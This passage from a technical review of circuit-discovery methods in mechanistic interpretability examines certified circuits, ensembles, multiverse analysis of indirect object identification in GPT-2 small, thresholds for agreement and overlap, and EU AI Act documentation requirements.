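The guarantee concerns datasets that differ from the original by up to $r$ edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability at least $p^r$, random deletion removes every edited example, and what remains of the two datasets is identical. The edits can therefore change a selection probability by at most $1-p^r$. If the probability starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

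$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

The certified radius is this limit rounded down. In the main image experiments, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, so the limit is 1.17 and the certificate covers one edit.

The theorem states that every certified decision stays the same within this radius, but the proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. With these settings, one edit could lower a selection probability from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still select the component, but a new certification would abstain on it, so the certified circuit could change.

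Anani and colleagues tested the method mainly on ResNet-101, an image classifier, with a separate circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes. They found each circuit from 50 images, set all channels outside it to zero, and measured how often the reduced model classified images of that class correctly. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
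|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the model's classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits reached their best accuracy with 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. They also beat a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the stricter threshold added to the benefit of averaging.

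These scores do not measure faithfulness, however. The full model gets 7% on ImageNet-A, so a circuit that gets 94% behaves very differently from it. A circuit that assigned its own class to every image would score 100%. The circuits may be doing something close to this, since they score 98% on ImageNet-O, which contains pictures of objects that belong to none of the model's classes.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the certification with 40 random seeds. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.973, and even in the ten least stable classes, every pair overlapped by more than 0.95. The seeds changed which images the procedure deleted in each run, but the original 50 images stayed the same. The high overlap therefore shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the selection probabilities. It isn't comparable to the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found for EAP-IG, because each of their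 circuits came from a single resampled dataset.

The method also produced smaller circuits in GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG and 100 prompts per task. For indirect object identification, the certified circuit had 13% of the edges and the ordinary circuit had 30%, and both were 100% accurate. The certificate covered nine edits.

The largest language certificates, which cover 42 to 59 edits, are harder to interpret. They use a deletion probability of 0.99, so a run keeps one of the 100 prompts on average, and about 37% of runs should keep none ($0.99^{100}\approx0.37$). Certification requires a selection probability above a threshold of at least 0.85, so an edge can pass only if the method selects it even without any prompts, or if the implementation avoids empty samples. Avoiding empty samples would violate the theorem's requirement that deletions be independent.

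### Why a stable circuit need not be unique

A certificate describes how a procedure responds to changes in the data, and a procedure can respond consistently because it always breaks ties the same way. The OR gate makes this easy to see. Suppose that every prompt activates both signals and that the discovery method runs many times on random subsets of the prompts:

| Discovery method | Selection probability of $a$ and $b$ | Certified result | Output of certified circuit |
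|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, always testing $a$ first | 0 and 1 | $a$ out, $b$ in | 1 |
| ACDC, random order | 1/2 and 1/2 | abstain on both | 0 |
| EAP | 0 and 0 | both out | 0 |
| EAP-IG, keeping two edges | 1 and 1 | both in | 1 |

Reversing ACDC's fixed order would certify $a$ as in and $b$ as out. An edge certified as out can therefore still be important. EAP certifies both edges as out, although the output depends entirely on them.

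Randomizing the order shows that the choice is arbitrary, but it also leaves the certified circuit empty. Publishing only that circuit would hide the redundancy that the split vote revealed. CIRCUS would at least list both edges as contingent if each appeared under half of its settings.

### Combining scores from different methods

Researchers can also combine methods before choosing a circuit, by merging the methods' scores for each edge. CEAP is meant to make a single score less noisy, while an ensemble relies on different methods making different errors. In the OR gate, EAP scores both edges 0 and EAP-IG scores them 1/2. Averaging gives each edge 1/4, so both can still be selected, while taking the minimum gives each 0 and discards them.

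In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of merging scores. Taking the maximum is roughly a union of circuits and taking the minimum is roughly an intersection, but the mean worked best. Their strongest entry was the ensemble mentioned earlier, which combines attribution patching with a learned mask.

| Task and model | Performance ratio, EAP-IG | Performance ratio, ensemble | Distance from model, EAP-IG | Distance from model, ensemble |
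|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average | 1.59 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The ensemble improved performance on all three tasks, but on average it did not improve faithfulness, if faithfulness means how closely a circuit matches the full model's behavior. In the official report, Arad and colleagues list slightly different baseline scores and also find no clear winner among the entries, because the best method depends on the metric.

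The same method can have a performance ratio far above 1 and a distance from the model near 0 because the benchmark builds a different circuit for each metric, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* entry. The benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores for the performance ratio, which favors edges that help the right answer, and by their absolute scores for the distance.

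Their entry tested whether more stable edges give better circuits. They computed EAP-IG scores on ten resampled datasets and found that 9.1% of edges for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and 6.5% for multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 changed sign. They then kept only edges whose scores were consistent in sign. On the validation data, this raised the performance ratio for all six combinations of model and task, but for four of them it also increased the distance from the model, which means those circuits were less faithful by that measure. For indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, the distance rose from 0.03 to 0.28.

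Averaging also can't recover an interaction that every method in the ensemble misses. If every method scores edges one at a time from a clean run, as exact patching and EAP do, the average score for each edge of an OR gate is still zero. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) address this by patching sets of attention heads together and holding some later heads at their normal values so that those heads can't compensate for the patch.

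The new scores change the ranking of the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small. Under ordinary patching, the backup heads have an effect of 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14, because the backups take over when the main heads are patched. With the new method, the main heads score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Across five tasks and three models, the method also scored higher on average than attribution methods, both when its circuits ran alone and when the researchers removed them from the model. But its single ranking of heads doesn't show which ones can replace one another.

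## Reporting a circuit together with its alternatives

Merging several circuits into one hides how much the originals disagreed. Researchers can publish the disagreement instead. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in psychology, called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists every defensible option for each choice in the analysis, runs all the combinations, and reports the full spread of results.

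Three choices with four, three and two options give 24 specifications, and most papers report only one. If the researchers tried others first, readers can't tell how much the result depends on the one they reported. Simmons and colleagues warned in 2011 that such undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant.

A Rashomon set contains every acceptable circuit under one specification, while a multiverse contains one circuit from each of several specifications. A multiverse can therefore miss alternatives. With ACDC in the OR gate, for example, it would miss one unless the researcher also varied the order of testing. A multiverse can also include circuits that do the task badly, because some specifications may return them.

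### A multiverse for indirect object identification

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a large multiverse analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to test whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would write the same statement about it for a regulator. Mahale registered the plan before the main experiment and took every analysis option from published software.

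The seven choices in the plan gave 18,480 specifications. One of the seven discovery objectives, which determine how the software scores edges, crashed on every run, leaving 15,840 specifications. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement. The main version names the part of the model where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads over the components (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine combinations occurred. Mahale measures their disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

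$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications that gave a statement and $n_c$ is the number that gave statement $c$. If six of ten specifications give one statement and four give another, the flip rate is $1-(6\cdot5+4\cdot3)/(10\cdot9)$, or about 53%.

The flip rate in the full study was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Less detailed statements flipped less often, but the flip rate was still 57.3% with the layer band alone and 39.5% with the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, which has only two versions.

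Mahale then held each choice fixed in turn, comparing only specifications that shared the same option.

| Choice held fixed | Working options | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

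The seed determines which prompts a run samples, so the last row shows that sampling noise contributes almost nothing here. The metric matters most, but holding it constant still leaves a flip rate of 59.4%. Mahale concludes that a standards body could not solve the problem by standardizing only one choice.

Standardizing both the ablation and the source of the corrupted prompts might help much more than standardizing only one. The interaction between the two accounts for 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, and fixing only one leaves most of such an interaction in place. Mahale gives no flip rate for fixing both, but it would be worth measuring because circuit size explains much of the disagreement.

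### The effect of circuit size

The circuits come in ten sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. The median pair has a Jaccard overlap of 0.04, but the median could not have been much higher, because two circuits of very different sizes can't overlap much. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits their overlap to 0.04. Even if all circuits of the same size were identical and every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one, the median would be only 0.05.

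The average overlap is more informative. It was 0.14, far above the roughly 0.003 for random circuits of the median size, but only about half the 0.29 that the circuits' sizes allow in that ideal case.

Circuit size also affects the statements. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. Also removing the size class from the statement lowered it slightly, to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the discovered circuits contain some information about where the behavior is located.

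The 27% flip rate is an average across all circuit sizes. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges yield the same statement, so their flip rate is zero. At the smaller sizes, the flip rate ranges from 34% to 58%, and is about 45% when those sizes are pooled. The agreement among the large circuits is probably weak evidence about the model, because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges include all 156 components and so also yield a single statement.

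These large circuits also explain why "early layers, distributed" is the most common statement. The counts imply that 2,692 of the 3,107 circuits behind it have at least 5,000 edges, or 15% of the model's edges. The two leading statements mostly contrast large circuits with small ones, and a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one that covers nearly the whole model. The statements therefore need not contradict each other, though Mahale describes them as contradictory because one points to early layers and the other to late ones.

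### Whether the circuits do the task

Many of the circuits can't do the task they are meant to explain. The smallest circuits average 51% accuracy, and guessing between two names would give 50%. Average accuracy rises to 95% as the circuits get larger, but a third of them have only 10 edges. No careful analyst would base a statement to a regulator on a circuit that performs at chance, so the 73.2% doesn't measure how often two careful analysts would disagree.

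The evaluation metrics are probably part of the reason. The threshold rule kept 99.7% of specifications using comprehensiveness but 22% to 37% of those using the other three metrics, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the final pool. In research on explanations, comprehensiveness usually measures the damage done by removing the selected part, so it can favor edges that are necessary but can't do the task alone.

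A stricter accuracy test might not fix the method. If only the largest circuits passed, the flip rate could fall almost to zero, but the remaining statement can apply to a circuit just because the circuit is large. Mahale would need to repeat the analysis on circuits that are both accurate and small.

Mahale does test whether the circuits might be different versions of one mechanism, which Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded about their copying circuits. The test compares which prompts each circuit gets right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts about whether the answer was right or wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

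$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. The result was 0.015, and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

A kappa near zero shows that the circuits do not tend to fail on the same prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about the prompts they get right. Two circuits with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors have a kappa of zero and are both right on about 90% of prompts. They could share most of a mechanism and fail on different prompts because each lacks a few different edges. The copying circuits in the Pythia models agreed about as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, so their kappa would also be close to zero, even though they worked well on one another's prompts. For circuits at 51% accuracy,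 a low kappa mainly confirms that they aren't doing the task.

Mahale's kappa is meaningful only if every circuit was run on the same prompts, and Mahale doesn't say whether they were. The seed determines the prompts, so comparing runs with different seeds could pair outputs for unrelated sentences, which would push kappa toward zero whatever the circuits compute. A better test would be to run the accurate circuits on a common set of prompts and to remove them from the full model one at a time and in pairs.

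### How far the result extends

The study covers one model and one task, and all its discovery methods are forms of attribution patching, so it doesn't test ACDC or learned masks. The flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale describes it as one because the software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. The rate is an average over pairs, so adding specifications that agree with the majority would lower it.

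Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M that keeps the same choices but uses three seeds instead of five. It had not run when the paper appeared in August 2026, and no results seem to be public as of early December. A second task is designed but has not run either.

The strongest result so far is the flip rate of 34% to 58% among same-size circuits with fewer than 5,000 edges. It shows that published settings of one family of methods can place the same behavior in different parts of the same model, and that circuit size can't explain the difference. The flip rate doesn't measure how often this would happen among circuits that pass a reasonable test of faithfulness.

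### What the EU AI Act requires

Mahale presents the statements as material for the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires. According to the European Commission's current *Article 11* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must prepare this documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. It must contain at least the items in Annex IV, which smaller companies may give in a simplified form.

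The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page does not mention circuits or any other account of a model's internal mechanisms. Mahale relies mainly on two of its items. Point 2(b) requires the design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, and what the system is designed to optimize. A provider could probably describe these without reverse-engineering the model. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers (the organizations using the system) interpret its outputs. Mahale leaves out the reference to deployers when quoting this point, which makes it look more like a requirement to explain the model itself.

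Much of the rest of Annex IV concerns evidence about behavior and development. Point 2(g), for example, requires a description of the testing procedures, data and metrics, and dated and signed test reports.

The statements for affected people come from a different provision, Article 86. According to the text on the RGPD's *Article 86* page, a person subject to certain decisions based on a high-risk system can demand an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could explain which facts about an applicant counted against a loan without knowing which of the model's layers processed them.

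A provider might therefore choose to include circuits as evidence, and the case for reporting their alternatives does not depend on a legal duty to supply circuits. If a provider uses a circuit to support a statement about the system, the authority reading it needs to know whether another reasonable analysis would have supported a different statement.

The documentation duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because technical standards were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The amendment did not change Annex IV.

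Standards for interpretability evidence are even less mature. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) identifies verification as a central challenge for regulation, especially whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. It describes this problem as largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

### An agreement threshold for statements

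Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a statement is reliable enough to submit. The analyst declares every defensible specification, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. A language model may not do this step, because its own variability would add to that of the circuits. The analyst then calculates the share of specifications behind the most common statement,

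$$\pi^*=\max_c\frac{n_c}{N},$$

and may submit that statement if

$$\pi^*\ge1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Mahale considers tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require agreement of 95%, 90% and 80%. The 41.1% in the GPT-2 study fails all three. The analyst also has to report the flip rate, how many specifications each option lost to the threshold rule, and how the results change within groups such as circuits of equal size.

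This rule spares a regulator from having to decide which ablation or metric is correct. It also tests the statement itself, so two circuits with different edges count as agreeing if they support the same conclusion. For many purposes, agreement on the conclusion matters more than edge overlap.

However, the result depends on how the analyst counts specifications. Suppose zero ablation leads to one statement and mean ablation to another, so each statement has a 50% share. Adding three slight variants of zero ablation that lead to the same statement raises its share to 80%, enough to pass at the loosest tolerance. Requiring a citation for each option limits this, but published options can also be nearly identical, so the regulator would still have to judge whether the list is balanced.

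A statement can also pass because it is vague. For example, nearly every specification would support the statement that indirect object identification involves attention heads. Agreement across specifications also doesn't make a statement true. Every EAP run in a multiverse analysis of an OR gate would wrongly indicate that neither edge matters.

When a statement fails the threshold, the evidence may still support another one, so the analyst should look for a statement that covers the alternatives and test it directly. For example, if half the searches in an OR gate return $a$ and half return $b$, neither "the model uses $a$" nor "the model uses $b$" can pass. But removing the edges separately and together supports the statement that either one is enough.

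### An overlap threshold for circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits is above 0.8. Researchers can still publish a circuit that falls short, with a warning that its structure may be unreliable. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and say that the field needs to discuss it.

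Two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. Two 200-edge circuits can reach 0.8 even if each has 22 edges the other lacks, but two seven-edge circuits must be identical, so a researcher could improve the score by keeping more edges. Méloux and colleagues resampled eight combinations of model and task, and only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached 0.8.

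Like a certificate, this threshold can't detect a method that always breaks ties the same way. Méloux and colleagues recommend two further checks that partly address this. The first is to repeat the search with different settings and disclose when a mechanism appears under only some of them. The second is to vary the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, they corrupted prompts with random noise at nine amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and their overlap varied most at around 0.2.

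A report needs both kinds of figure because the same results can pass one threshold and fail the other. If many weak edges appear only some of the time while the same layers always dominate, the circuit fails the overlap threshold but a statement about layers passes Mahale's. If each search reliably returns its own circuit, every search can pass the overlap threshold even though the circuits differ in which layers matter.

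### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a review process and set no numerical threshold. They argue that much of what researchers know about a finding's reliability never reaches a paper, because replications, failed attempts and corrections to a single plot end up in forum comments, private messages and social media threads. They want a shared platform where researchers can attach such results to a published claim at any time.

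Under the proposal, researchers would also turn recurring lessons into guidelines that remain open to revision. Lan and colleagues compare these guidelines to established standards in other fields, such as the minimum information that biologists must report about a microarray experiment. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone later disproved an assumption, everyone following a claim that relied on it would receive a warning.

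Their main example is an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors reproduce the study's main results and find no fault with its corrupted prompts. They then see that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the logit difference between urgent and non-urgent, several components that looked important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim until the researchers repeat the study with a better metric.

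In this example, counting specifications in a multiverse would give the probability and the logit difference equal weight, so their disagreement would lower the agreement score even if one of them were wrong for the question. A reviewer can judge whether one is wrong and remove it. Mahale included only published options, but one of them could not run, so publication is a weak test of whether an option is defensible.

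Lan and colleagues also describe a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains the evidence needed to claim minimality. In a toy explanation of indirect object identification, the tool found evidence for most items on its list, including sufficiency and necessity. It found no check across several initializations and no exploration of ties during pruning, the two omissions most likely to hide an alternative circuit. The tool checks only the text, so it can't determine whether an experiment was sound.

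Continuous review would suit circuits because a new search can reveal an alternative circuit years after publication. But the platform does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on users they have not recruited. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. Researchers can adopt the reporting part now by publishing their settings, data and code in a form that lets others recalculate the results.

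### An example report

The copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues provides nearly everything such a report needs. The example below uses its results for Pythia-1.4B.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which edges are enough for the model to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, when all other edges carry signals from another input? |
| Specifications tried | ACDC with four word-frequency bands and a mixture, three draws of prompts each (15 circuits, averaging 2.8% of the edges). EAP and EAP-IG for comparison. Zero and mean ablation as checks. |
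| Specifications not tried | Learned masks, different testing orders in ACDC, separate token positions. |
| Overlap at matched size | ACDC and EAP: 0.25. ACDC and EAP-IG: 0.28. Chance: 0.01. |
| Overlap between ACDC circuits | Same frequency band: 0.385. Different bands: 0.366. Sizes vary. |
| Accuracy and transfer | 88% on a circuit's own condition. 92% when circuits for rarer words run on more common words, 72% in the other direction. |
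| Other functional tests | Removing any one circuit from the full model reduces accuracy to below 0.5%. Circuits have near-zero accuracy under zero ablation. |
| Known alternatives | Circuits from different draws share only part of their edges but work about equally well on one another's prompts. EAP-IG's circuits of the same size mostly fail at the task, so they are not working alternatives. Nobody has searched for circuits designed to differ. |
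| Claim supported | About 3% of the edges are enough for most of this copying when the others carry resampled signals, and more than one such set works. On the tested prompts, the full model fails without any one of these sets. |
| Claims not supported | That every edge in a given circuit is necessary, that the circuit works without background signals, or that the model has only one way to copy. |

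The overlap between the repeated ACDC circuits is far below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest, although this study drew new prompts three times per condition instead of running 100 bootstrap resamples. The report should therefore include a warning not to rely on the exact list of edges. It can still support the claim about sufficiency, because that claim is based on running the circuits and measuring their accuracy.

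The separate entry for untried specifications shows other researchers where to look next. If someone trains a mask and finds an equally accurate circuit of the same size that shares almost no edges with the ACDC circuits, the measured accuracy of the original circuits would stay the same. But the entry on alternatives would change, and researchers would need to recheck any safety argument that named particular edges.
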